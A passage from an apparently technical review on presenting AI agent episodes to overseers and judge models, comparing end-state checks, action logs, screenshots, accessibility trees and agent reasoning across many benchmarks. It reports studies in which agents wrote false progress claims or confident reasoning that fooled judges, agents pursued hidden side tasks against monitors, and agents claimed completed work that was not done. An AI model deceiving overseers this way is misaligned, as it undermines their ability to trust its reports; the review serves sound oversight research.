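where p₁ and p₂ are the expected accuracies. A true gap equal to the observed one requires about 1,690 judgments per display, and a gap of exactly 4 points requires about 1,840. At four judgments per person per display, the first figure means more than 420 people. With only 48 judgments per display, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 73% to about 94%, but little chance of detecting a modest one.

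These figures are for overall accuracy. If half the episodes are failures, only half the judgments count toward the false acceptance rate, so an experiment about false acceptance may need twice as many judgments. Wrong labels also increase the number needed, partly because they shrink the measured gap between views. At the error rate implied by 89.3% agreement, this effect alone increases the number by about 27%.

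### Pairing and clustering

Comparing views on the same episodes can reduce the number of judgments an experiment needs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains this for two models that answer the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to two views. Some episodes are hard with any view, and subtracting one score from the other on each episode removes that shared difficulty. If the two views' scores have equal variance and a correlation of r, pairing them by episode multiplies the variance of the difference between views by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of judgments needed.

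Suppose a judge model judges 500 episodes in both views:

| | Correct with view B | Wrong with view B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with view A | 345 | 20 | 365 |
| Wrong with view A | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Total | 385 | 115 | 500 |

Verdicts are correct 77% of the time with view B and 73% with view A. A paired analysis gives a confidence interval of +1.0 to +7.0 points for the difference, while ignoring the pairing would give −1.4 to +9.4. The paired interval is narrower because the comparison depends only on the 60 episodes where exactly one view led to a correct verdict. View B did so in 40 of them and view A in 20. By McNemar's test, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time if the views were equally good.

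Clustered judgments, such as several by one careful person or several of one confusing episode, provide less information than the same number from unrelated people and episodes. If different people use each view, each makes m judgments, and the correlation between two judgments by the same person is r, the variance of the estimated difference between views grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With four judgments each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so 48 judgments provide only as much information as 30 independent ones. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by ignoring clustering.

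For paired data, let dᵢ be the difference between the two views' scores on pair i, and d̄ the average difference over all n pairs. Miller's clustered standard error is equivalent to adding up the deviations dᵢ − d̄ within each cluster, squaring each total, and then computing

SE = √(sum of the squared totals) / n

Another approach is to resample whole clusters, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for paraphrased questions. In an experiment with people, judgments cluster by both person and task, so the analysis has to allow for both, for example with a mixed-effects model that gives each person and each task its own effect. Repeated runs of a judge model on one episode also form a cluster, and it is simplest to average them into one score.

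Clustering by task matters most when there are few tasks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study used eight. Having 420 people judge the same eight would give a precise comparison of the displays on those tasks, but little evidence about other tasks. Money is usually better spent on new episodes than on more judgments of old ones.

An experiment with five views has ten pairs to compare, and one of them may well look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, corrects for this across all pairs. It can also estimate power by simulation when the same items are hard for both sides of a comparison. The experimenter can also run a null test by collecting two sets of judgments with the same view and comparing them. If the analysis regularly shows a difference between the two sets, it is picking up noise.

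A non-significant difference between two views does not show that they are equally good. Someone who hopes to replace the full record with a summary should decide beforehand how large a loss of accuracy would be acceptable, say 5 points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the change in accuracy lies above −5 points. The interval of −13 to +21 points would fail this test because it includes losses of up to 13 points.

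## Choosing how much to show: the end result, the action log or the whole episode

In such an experiment, an overseer may see only the end result, the list of the agent's actions, or everything the agent saw and did. How much to show depends partly on which failures the overseer has to catch. One of the four failures in the table below is the lucky guess, a correct answer that the agent had no grounds for. For example, the agent might give a shop's correct closing time without having opened the shop's website.

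| Failure | End result | Action log | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong end state | Exposed if the view includes the wrong data | Exposed if an entry contains the error, such as a wrong amount | Exposed if the error appeared on screen or in an action |
| Forbidden or skipped step, correct end state | Hidden | Exposed to an overseer who knows the rule | Exposed to an overseer who knows the rule |
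| Side effect elsewhere | Hidden unless the view covers that place | Often exposed for commands, rarely for clicks | Exposed if it appeared on screen or in an action |
| Lucky guess | Hidden | Suspicious if no step looked up the answer | Exposed if the overseer looks for the answer in what the agent saw |

### Faults that leave the ending unchanged

Mohammadi tested how much seeing the steps helps a judge when the end result looks right. He took correct runs from a simulated customer-support desk and inserted a single fault into a copy of each. Four of his six fault types, including the skipped eligibility check, left the reply to the customer unchanged. He then subtracted the share of clean originals that a judge flagged from the share of faulty copies that it flagged.

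A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged runs with these four types of fault just as often as the clean originals, as we would expect when the request and reply are the same in both. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults. On a newer version of the software that ran the model, it flagged 20–26% of the same faults, and again flagged the clean originals equally often. The same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs when it saw every step and was told to check each one.

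The instruction explains part of that gain. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the difference fell from 100 points to 69. It still caught every refund that skipped the check or had the wrong amount, but it caught only 6 of 50 cases where the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy. Seeing the steps also didn't make the model check the reply, and it accepted a run in which the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. These results come from one small model and one simulated workplace, but they show why an experiment on coverage should keep the instruction fixed or vary it separately.

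### The last screen or more of the episode on a phone

*MobileJudgeBench*, the dataset in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, contains 931 episodes in which four agents attempted 289 tasks in 68 Android apps. Two to four annotators labelled each episode from its screenshots, actions and agent reasoning, and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 492 episodes successful and 439 failed. The researchers then ran six judging methods with each of five judge models, and measured these accuracies (in percent):

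| Method and view | Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | GLM-4.6V | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3, final state: last screenshot and its element tree | 81.5 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| A3, essential states: groups of screenshots, checked against a model's list of subgoals | 80.0 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 81.3 |
| AndroidArena: actions and screen elements as text | 84.6 | 88.2 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 79.0 |
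| AgentRewardBench: last screenshot, its elements and a summary of the steps | 84.9 | 82.8 | 89.3 | 86.1 | 87.2 |
| SPA-Bench: all screenshots, with actions marked on them | 80.1 | 90.6 | 89.8 | 82.2 | 84.7 |
| Simple baseline: actions and up to 48 screenshots | 85.7 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 86.0 |

The simple baseline beat the last-screen method with every model, by 4 to 14 points. The AgentRewardBench method also shows only the last screenshot but adds an account of the steps, and it beat the last-screen method by 3 to 9 points. Much of the last-screen method's shortfall may therefore come from lacking a record of what the agent did, rather than from lacking more screenshots.

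Showing more of the episode did not always help. With Qwen, the method that showed every screenshot scored slightly lower than the one that showed only the last screen. The precision and recall figures imply that the every-screenshot method accepted about 40% of the failed episodes, compared with 20% for the last-screen method.

Most of the baseline's advantage came from fewer false rejections. With GPT-5-mini, the published figures imply that false rejection fell from 38% with the last screen to 5% with the baseline, while false acceptance rose from 7% to 14%. False acceptance was also higher with the baseline than with the last screen for three of the other four models. Showing more of the episode may therefore not help someone who mainly wants to stop bad work from getting through.

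The methods differ in their prompts as well as in what they show the judge. The baseline's prompt includes instructions that an agent may complete the task midway, that corrected mistakes don't count against it, and that the judge should be neither too strict nor too lenient. These instructions may account for some of the drop in false rejections. When the researchers left out the two A3 methods, which were the weakest, the choice of judge model explained 49% of the variance in accuracy and the choice of method only 11%.

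The researchers also ran controlled comparisons, in which they kept the baseline's prompt and its list of actions and changed only the other material. All of these versions used roughly the same total number of pixels:

| Material added to the actions | Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 3 screenshots at full resolution | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| The same 3, with element trees | 84.1 | 86.7 |
| The same 3, with agent reasoning | 83.8 | 88.8 |
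| The same 3, with both | 84.1 | 89.9 |
| Up to 16 screenshots at 1/4 resolution | 86.5 | 91.2 |
| Up to 48 screenshots at 1/16 resolution | 85.6 | 90.6 |
| Up to 192 screenshots at 1/64 resolution | 82.3 | 86.6 |

Going from 3 screenshots to 16 raised accuracy by 2.7 and 4.1 points, even though each picture was less sharp. This is the study's best evidence that covering more of the episode helps. Raising the limit from 48 screenshots to 192 lowered accuracy by 3.3 and 4.0 points, probably because the pictures became too blurred. Only 12 of the 931 episodes had more than 48 screenshots, so the larger limit added almost no new material.

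Adding element trees alone changed accuracy by less than half a point. Adding the agent's reasoning alone raised accuracy by 1.7 points with GPT-5-mini, a net gain of about 16 correctly judged episodes, but made no difference with Qwen. These tests used only 3 screenshots, so the effects might be different with 16.

Some errors persisted even when the judge was given the evidence it needed. The researchers examined 48 episodes that GPT-5-mini misjudged with at least four of the five methods taken from earlier work. In 12 of them, the judge relied too heavily on the last screen. For example, one agent created the requested folder and then moved to another location, and the judge treated the final screen as a sign of failure. Three of the five methods include earlier screens or their text, so at least two of those three must have failed in each episode. With those methods, the judge seems not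 to have used the evidence it had, so adding screenshots may not be enough to fix the problem.

In another seven episodes, no screenshot clearly showed the change. One agent added songs to a playing queue but never opened the queue, so an overseer would have to inspect the app itself to be sure.

### Where coding episodes go wrong

A view of the ending may show that an agent failed without showing where it went wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, located the turning points in failed runs on *SWE-bench Verified*, a benchmark of real software issues. They rebuilt the state that the agent had reached after a given step, restarted the agent from there many times, and tested each result. The share of restarts that succeeded estimates

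V(hₜ) = P(success | history up to step t, remaining step budget)

The decisive step is the one where V drops most. In one run, V fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 at step 6, when a file search led the agent to the wrong part of the program.

The researchers applied this method to 47 failed runs on tasks that the agent sometimes solved. The decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. In 81% of cases, the agent was only reading something at that step. An explicit failure signal, such as an error message or a failing test, appeared after the first edit in 40 runs, and the other seven had no such signal. For a weaker agent, the median was 27% over 60 failed runs.

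The exact locations of the decisive steps are less certain than the overall pattern. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps rather than at one. When the researchers simulated repeating their procedure, it identified the same decisive step only 28% of the time.

The end of a run may be enough for a pass-or-fail verdict if it includes the final code and a good set of tests. A failing test somewhere in the log is weaker evidence, because agents often trigger one on the way to a correct fix. The beginning matters more for deciding where to restart an agent or how to improve it. This agent's runs averaged 61 steps, so 28% of the way through an average run is about step 17. A view of the last 30 steps would start at step 32 and omit that point.

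An overseer who sees the early steps may still not recognize the decisive one. Shen and colleagues had four judge models read the transcripts and name the earliest mistake, and only 7 of 188 answers on failed runs matched the decisive step. Two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also named a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, so an overseer who looks through a whole episode for mistakes may reject more good work. The researchers estimated that restarting at the measured points would raise success on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the steps the judges named would lower it by 3 to 8 points.

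An action log can also make a failed run look promising. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared the changes that three coding agents made with the developers' own fixes. Even in failed runs, the agents found the right files 72–81% of the time, so an overseer who sees the right file in a log learns little about whether the run succeeded. Failed runs were also longer on average, so length was again a rough clue to failure.

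### What step-by-step judging adds

An end-state check usually gives the same score to an agent that fails immediately and one that fails near the end. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals that an agent has to complete in order. For each step of an episode, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The 67,264 labels took more than 5,000 hours of human work.

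The researchers then had judge models label every step of an episode in a single request. They scored each kind of label with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to yes and no answers. Here are the results for the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, and for a second human who labelled the episodes independently:

| Question about each step | Judge model | Second human |
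|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Was the subgoal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognizing completed work, but much worse at recognizing progress and impossible subgoals. It called a subgoal impossible 5.1% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the annotators. Wang and colleagues suggest that judgments about progress and impossibility are more subjective. For example, a menu option may seem to be missing until someone opens the right submenu. Their judge is therefore more reliable for measuring how far an agent got than for deciding whether a particular step was sensible.

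Step-by-step labels can reveal problems that aren't visible from a correct end state. In one episode, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 steps in a row on actions unrelated to the goal. The labels also show how long agents persist with impossible subgoals, from about 10 steps for Claude Opus 5 to 81 for MiniMax M3. Other episodes revealed basic problems, such as MiniMax M3 repeatedly missing the button it was trying to click.

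However, *OSWorld-Pro* doesn't compare a step-by-step judge with an end-state check on the same episodes, so it doesn't show which gives more accurate pass-or-fail verdicts. Unlike an end-state check, the paper's scoring could also give credit for work the agent later undid, because it counts a subgoal as completed if any step completed it.

### When the end result is enough

A program can check an outcome with almost no computation by comparing a database with the expected result, while the *OSWorld-Pro* judge needed about 145,000 input tokens per episode. Rosset and colleagues' annotators also agreed with each other more on outcomes than on process, and their verifier agreed more with human labels on outcomes too.

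Judging only the outcome also leaves the agent free to work in its own way. Majgaonkar and colleagues describe a case in which an agent fixed Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that it skipped the files on its ignore list. The developers' fix was more efficient and removed some duplicated code, but both worked. An overseer who expected the developers' steps might reject the agent's fix even though it would pass a test of the result.

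An end-state check has this advantage only if it allows for different correct results. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an audit of the scripts that check final states in *OSWorld-Verified*, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Two annotators found no failed runs that the scripts had accepted, but among the rejected runs one found 37 successes and the other 35, with 34 in common. The main causes of the wrong rejections were unclear instructions and tasks with several valid solutions.

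The end result is not enough to judge an agent's work when the task includes rules about how to do it. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of two agents that file the same dispute over a bank transaction and leave identical final records. The bank requires written confirmation from the customer, but only one agent tells the customer this and gives the address. The researchers ran seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Of 840 runs, 582 reached the correct end state, but only 116 of those also followed the required process. The other 466, or 80% of the runs with a correct outcome, would pass a check that looked only at the outcome. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such cases "corrupt successes".

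Checking the process as well as the end state could also change which agent someone chooses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1 each reached the correct end state in 77.5% of their runs, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed both checks in 13.3% of runs and GLM-5.1 in 21.7%.

The judge model's mistakes in *CXBench* are unlikely to explain most of this gap. On 120 runs that an expert also judged, the judge wrongly failed 4 of the 27 that followed the process and wrongly passed 10 of the 93 that did not. The researchers used these runs to develop the judge, so its error rates on new runs may be higher.

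The size of the gap also depends on which rules count. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score contained at least one procedural violation. But the most common type in the agent's runs was sending text to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which often doesn't affect the result. Yu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they let GPT-5.4 submit requests itself instead of leaving that to the surrounding software. Only 0.8% of its runs passed both checks, but 18.3% did when the researchers removed the rules about how to submit. Before comparing views, an experimenter should therefore decide which violations make an episode a failure, and should report minor ones separately.

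## Choosing between screenshots, page text and accessibility trees

After deciding how much of an episode to show, an experimenter has to choose whether to present each page or screen to the overseer as a screenshot, text, or an accessibility tree. Each format leaves out information that may determine the overseer's verdict.

### What each format includes and leaves out

A screenshot shows images, colors and layout as a user would see them. It leaves out anything off screen and anything the browser doesn't draw, such as the address behind a link. In one *VeriCUA* case, the last screenshot shows cheap shoes, but the accessibility tree shows that the agent was on a keyword search page instead of the category page, and that some listed prices were above the user's limit.

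An accessibility tree lists each element's role (such as "button"), label and state. It may also cover off-screen parts of the page, depending on how the experimenter records it. The software Lù and colleagues used for their agents can restrict the tree to visible elements, but they left that setting off. On Android phones, according to *MobiBench* (2025), the tree describes the elements on screen. This may be one reason adding element trees barely changed accuracy in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*.

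Accessibility trees don't contain the pictures on a page. In one scenario that Rosset and colleagues count as a success, an agent finds female cardiologists without stating that they are women, and photos on the page support its choice. An overseer who saw only the tree might not be able to confirm the result.

Trees also give little idea of where things are on the page. Lù and colleagues describe a user who asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and a judge without the screenshot believed it. Trees also depend on the labels developers provide, and *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) lists missing labels and unlabelled controls as a known problem.

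Page text usually means the words on a page without its structure. It can include a long article in full, but it doesn't show which box a user has ticked. The page's HTML contains much more, but *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) rejected it as an input for agents because it uses far more tokens (the units of text a model processes) than a screenshot or an accessibility tree.

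Sometimes none of these formats is enough. *OpenComputer* points out that many conditions for success, such as whether a file was saved, are hidden in an application's internal state.

### The same dialog in each format

This is roughly how the dialog in the calendar example would look in a screenshot:

```
+----------------------------------+
|  Delete recurring event          |
|                                  |
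|  ( ) This event                  |
|  ( ) This and following events   |
|  (o) All events                  |
|                                  |
|                   Cancel    OK   |
+----------------------------------+
```

The accessibility tree might contain these lines:

```
[41] dialog "Delete recurring event"
  [42] radio "This event", checked=false
  [43] radio "This and following events", checked=false
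  [44] radio "All events", checked=true
  [45] button "Cancel"
  [46] button "OK"
```

The screenshot and the accessibility tree both show the agent's mistake. The dot in the screenshot is small, so an overseer could miss it, and it might not be visible if the image is shrunk. The tree gives the choice in words, along with the number 44 that appears in the action log. Plain page text would list the three options without showing which one the agent selected, so it would not reveal the mistake.

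If the developer had left out the labels, line 44 might contain only "radio, checked=true". The overseer would then need the screenshot to find out what the agent had chosen.

### Trees cut for length

A busy web page can produce a very long accessibility tree, which experimenters may shorten to fit a judge's input. *VeriCUA*'s software writes one line per element, drops unnamed elements that have no recorded properties, and cuts names to 110 characters. Each time the judge reads a tree, it gets at most 150 lines and a count of the elements left out, which it can search for.

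Shortening a tree can remove the decisive fact. Websites often add a dialog at the end of the page's code, so the first 150 lines of the calendar's tree might list a week of events and leave out the dialog. If the judge then accepted the episode, it would be because it wasn't shown the dialog, even though the experimenter had saved the full tree.

A safer way to shorten an accessibility tree is to first keep any open dialog, the elements the agent used and the lines that changed since the previous step, then fill the remaining space with other parts of the tree. The view should also show how much was removed. Otherwise, an overseer may assume that an element missing from the shortened tree was also missing from the page. After the experiment, the experimenter can count the wrong verdicts that involved a removed element.

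### The AgentRewardBench comparison

Lù and colleagues directly compare screenshots and accessibility trees in their benchmark. Its episodes come from agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, which attempted 351 tasks from five benchmarks. Besides success, the experts recorded whether unnecessary actions could have caused side effects and whether the agent got stuck in a loop. The 89.3% agreement between annotators was measured only on GPT-4o's episodes on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks.

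The researchers tested the 12 judges on 1,106 of the 1,302 episodes, and the most precise, GPT-4o with a tree, reached 69.8% precision. The judge they designed received the goal and, for each step, the web address, the action and the agent's reasoning. It could also receive the last page as a screenshot, a tree or both. With GPT-4o mini as the judge model, the results were (in percent):

| Last page shown as | Precision | Recall | False acceptance | False rejection |
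|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 64.5 | 78.3 | 16 | 22 |
| Tree | 61.5 | 86.1 | 20 | 14 |
| Both | 62.1 | 81.7 | 18 | 18 |
| Neither | 60.7 | 73.9 | 17 | 26 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, which imply that 295 of the 1,106 episodes succeeded. The judge had the addresses, actions and reasoning even when it was given neither format, so the experiment measures how much the last page adds to that record. It doesn't compare a whole episode in screenshots with a whole episode in trees.

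The judge accepted 23 more successful episodes when shown the accessibility tree than when shown the screenshot, but it also accepted 32 more failed ones. For this mix of episodes, the screenshot is the better choice unless rejecting a success does at least 1.4 times as much harm as accepting a failure.

Precision was lower when the judge was given both formats than when it was given only the screenshot, and Lù and colleagues conclude that the extra information distracted the judge. But recall rose by 3.4 points, so the judge may simply have become more likely to accept episodes.

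The accessibility tree had a smaller downside with other judge models. It reduced false rejection by 3 to 8 points for all four models tested with each format. Judging by the published figures, it raised false acceptance by only about one point with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL, and slightly lowered it with GPT-4o.

Screenshots had no consistent advantage even on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of tasks that depend on images. Claude's precision there was 64.8% with the screenshot and 61.0% with the accessibility tree, but GPT-4o's was 60.7% and 63.0%. This may be because the agents' reasoning already described the relevant images.

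All of these judge models are now old, and the generative models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* used only text and exceeded 70% precision on episodes from the same benchmark.

### Why the side-effect and loop results are misleading

GPT-4o mini also answered the questions about side effects and loops (in percent):

| Last page shown as | Side effects: recall | Side effects: precision | Loops: recall | Loops: precision |
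|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 31.9 | 6.6 | 18.5 | 92.3 |
| Tree | 70.8 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 78.6 |
| Both | 31.9 | 6.5 | 16.8 | 92.5 |
| Neither | 76.4 | 7.2 | 59.1 | 78.1 |

GPT-4o mini seems to find more than twice as many side effects with the tree as with the screenshot, mainly because it flags more episodes. It flagged roughly 64% of all episodes with the tree and 31% with the screenshot. The recall figures imply that only about 72 of the 1,106 episodes, or 6.5%, had side effects, so a judge that flagged episodes at random would also have a precision of about 6.5%.

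About half of the episodes contained a loop, and 78–93% of the judge's loop flags were correct, which is much better than chance. But it found the most loops when it wasn't shown the last page.

Lù and colleagues don't explain these differences. Recall was low in both conditions that included a screenshot, so the image may have made the judge less inclined to report problems. For loops, most of the evidence is in the list of actions, and the last page may have distracted the judge from it. These are guesses, and the effect may be specific to GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o found 96–97% of loops with either format, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet found about 95%. Claude also found more side effects with the screenshot (44.4%) than with the tree (34.7%), with about 14% precision in both cases.

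### Results with newer judge models

*VeriCUA* tested its verifier on WebArena with Gemini 3 Flash:

| Input | Accuracy | Episodes decided from evidence | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 80.0% | 33% | 234,000 |
| Screenshots and trees | 80.0% | 75% | 252,000 |
| Trees | 76.7% | 85% | 178,000 |

When the verifier couldn't settle an episode from the evidence it gathered, it fell back on an initial judgment. With accessibility trees, it settled many more episodes but was no more accurate. The paper doesn't state the sample size for this test. The percentages would fit as few as 60 episodes, in which case the gap in accuracy comes from two episodes.

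Three simpler judges in the same paper assessed 715 WebArena episodes, first with screenshots and accessibility trees and then with the trees alone. Removing the screenshots lowered accuracy by 0.2 points for one judge and 1.0 for another, and raised it by 1.9 for the third. These small differences are hard to interpret because the reference labels came from WebArena's own checks, which reject some good work.

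Results for office software suggest that the best format depends on the application. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash inspect documents as an agent had left them. Screenshots worked best for Word, and screenshots combined with accessibility trees worked best for Excel. For PowerPoint, the tree alone did about as well as the combination. The Word result is particularly uncertain because it rests on only 24 episodes.

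*RiOSWorld* (2025), a benchmark of risky behavior by computer-using agents, found that adding screenshots generally made little difference to the judge's verdicts. The exceptions were office programs, which have complex interfaces, and account tasks, where the judge needed to see where the agent meant to click or type.

### Video and marked screenshots

In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge model on videos of episodes. Each video contains one screenshot per step, so it can miss a message that appears and disappears between steps. The trained judge was 84.7% accurate, compared with 80.3% for Seed-2.0 Pro and 75.0% for GPT-5.2.

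Its advantage came from recordings with synthetic failures, which the researchers created by pairing successful recordings with instructions that didn't match. They made much of the training data the same way. On actual agent runs, the judge scored 82.5%, the same as GPT-5.2 and below Seed-2.0 Pro's 85.1%.

Song and colleagues also report that video beats methods that use only the last screenshot, or the first and last. But only the video judge had been trained for the task, and the methods don't seem to have been scored on the same episodes and labels. The published precision and recall figures imply that about 75% of the Mac and Windows episodes were successes in the tests of the screenshot methods, compared with 50% in the test of the video judge. The comparison therefore can't show how much the video itself helped.

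Another option is set-of-marks, which adds a numbered box around each element in a screenshot. An overseer can then match "click [44]" in the log to a place in the picture. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) used these marks in a component that checks whether each of an agent's actions worked. Removing the marks lowered the agent's success rate by 2.72%. Results were also worse when the component used written descriptions of the changes instead of screenshots.

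But the marks don't always help agents. In *ProjGuard* (2026), an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 completed 56.4% of tasks with set-of-marks, 61.5% with plain screenshots and 68.0% with screenshots and accessibility trees. Both papers measured agents' success, so neither shows how marks affect how accurately a judge evaluates a whole episode.

### Evidence on human reviewers

There seem to be no direct tests of these formats on human reviewers. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) compared screenshots and accessibility trees, but as inputs to a model, in a study of when people intervene in an agent's work. Using both gave the highest accuracy per step (74.9%) but the lowest macro-F1 (0.160), so even for a model, the better format depended on the measure.

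Most people can take in a screenshot quickly but might have to read hundreds of lines of an accessibility tree, so it seems sensible for them to start with screenshots and open the tree only when necessary, as Lù and colleagues' experts did. A reviewer who uses a screen reader would need the text first.

### Which format to choose

The choice should depend on the fact that separates a success from the most likely or most harmful failure:

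| Deciding fact | Format to show |
|---|---|
| An image, color or position | Screenshot at readable resolution |
| The setting of a control, an exact value or a link's address | Tree, including the lines for that element |
| Wording on a long page | Page text, including the part off screen |
| The layout or contents of an office document | Screenshot and tree |
| Which element the agent clicked | Screenshot with the click marked, or the action log with the tree from that step |
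| Saved data, or a side effect on another page | Access to the environment, or a comparison of its state before and after |

If no single format would show all the likely failures, a reasonable starting point is a screenshot plus the accessibility tree lines for the elements the agent used. The experimenter should still test this combination against each format alone, because adding a second format hasn't reliably made judges more accurate.

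## Deciding whether to show the agent's own reasoning and claims

Screenshots and accessibility trees come from the agent's environment. Most records also contain text the agent wrote about its work, and an experimenter has to decide whether to show that to the overseer too.

### Evidence and testimony

Evidence is what the environment returned and what the surrounding software recorded, such as pages, clicks and changed files. Testimony is what the agent wrote about what it did, saw or intended, including its reasoning, progress notes and final message. In the calendar example, the dialog with "All events" selected is evidence, and the agent's "Done" is testimony.

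The source of the text matters more than its format. A list of completed steps may look like an action log, but if the agent wrote it, it is only the agent's claim, and a reviewer may believe it even when the browser shows that the steps weren't completed. Command output can also be the agent's claim, since a script that the agent wrote could print "all tests passed" without running any tests.

### What the reasoning adds

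An agent's actions often don't show why it took them. If the calendar agent wrote that it understood "my planning meeting" to mean the whole series, the overseer would learn that it had misread the request rather than clicked the wrong button. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) suggest that a model's reasoning may help reveal its goals, values and reasons for acting.

Sometimes the reasoning contains the only sign of a problem. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) tested monitors (overseers that look for misconduct) on agents with a hidden side task. Seeing the reasoning helped when the agent mentioned the side task there but its tool calls showed no trace of it. In the main tests, the researchers still showed the monitors only the agents' actions, because reasoning can be unavailable or misleading.

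Reasoning can also help predict whether a run will succeed. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a predictor that used only the reasoning ranked a random success above a random failure on the same task up to 88.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This result comes from one agent and 37 tasks, because the other two models in the study don't expose their reasoning.

An agent's reasoning can be clear but untrue. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes whether people can read the reasoning from whether it reflects how the model reached its answer and whether it matches the final output.

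### Changing only the agent's words

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how much false reasoning can mislead a judge. The researchers had a language model rewrite the agent's reasoning in 800 web-agent episodes, leaving every observation and action unchanged, so any systematic change in the verdicts must come from the rewritten reasoning. They tested nine judge models, which saw the screenshots and actions along with the reasoning.

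Some rewrites changed only the tone, making the agent sound more confident or more careful. Others added false claims about its progress, excuses based on website problems that had not occurred, or new interpretations of the task. In one episode, the user wanted a hotel from March 30, but the agent clicked March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict from failure to success when the reasoning was rewritten to say that the agent had chosen the right date, although the log still showed the wrong click.

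False claims of progress had the largest effect, raising false acceptance by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. A more confident tone typically raised it by 5 to 10 points. The table gives results for four of the judges, including a test in which the prompt warned them not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly:

| Judge model | False acceptance with original reasoning | Rise after false claims of progress | Rise with a warning |
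|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 42% | 36 points | 32 points |

The published rates imply that 360 of the episodes were failures. GPT-4o accepted 105 of them with the original reasoning and about 200 with the rewritten reasoning. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, its false acceptance rate still rose by 17.5 percentage points, so difficulty reading images can't explain the whole effect.

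A judge's performance with the original reasoning did not predict how easily false reasoning would mislead it. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same F1 score with the original reasoning, but false reasoning increased false acceptance more than three times as much for GPT-4o. An experimenter who expects misleading reasoning has to test its effect on the judge directly.

The researchers also tried agents that wrote misleading reasoning as they worked. They ran two agents on 50 tasks, telling one to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. The agents succeeded about equally often, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 20 and 23 percentage points.

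### What the remedies cost

None of the remedies fully solved the problem. Giving the judge a list of requirements to check helped less consistently than the warning. Taking a majority vote of 32 judgments instead of 4 reduced the rise caused by false progress claims by only about a tenth for GPT-4o. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer reduced the rise by about two fifths.

Removing the reasoning prevents this kind of manipulation, but it also removes useful information. Without the original reasoning, recall fell by up to 13 points and precision barely improved. The researchers conclude that the remedies mostly make judges stricter, not better at telling success from failure. The remedies may still be worthwhile if the verdicts are used to train agents, since training could reward persuasive reasoning.

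The study may overstate how much accuracy the judges lost. GPT-5 provided the reference labels for 500 of the episodes after reading the agents' original reasoning. If false claims in that reasoning led it to label some failures as successes, a judge that correctly rejected those episodes would be counted as missing successes. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all 50 tasks used to check it, but the published scores imply that one of the two verdicts, success or failure, occurred only two or four times in that sample.

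Ordinary reasoning seems to have helped less in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, where adding it raised accuracy slightly for one judge model and not at all for another.

### Stronger and weaker judges

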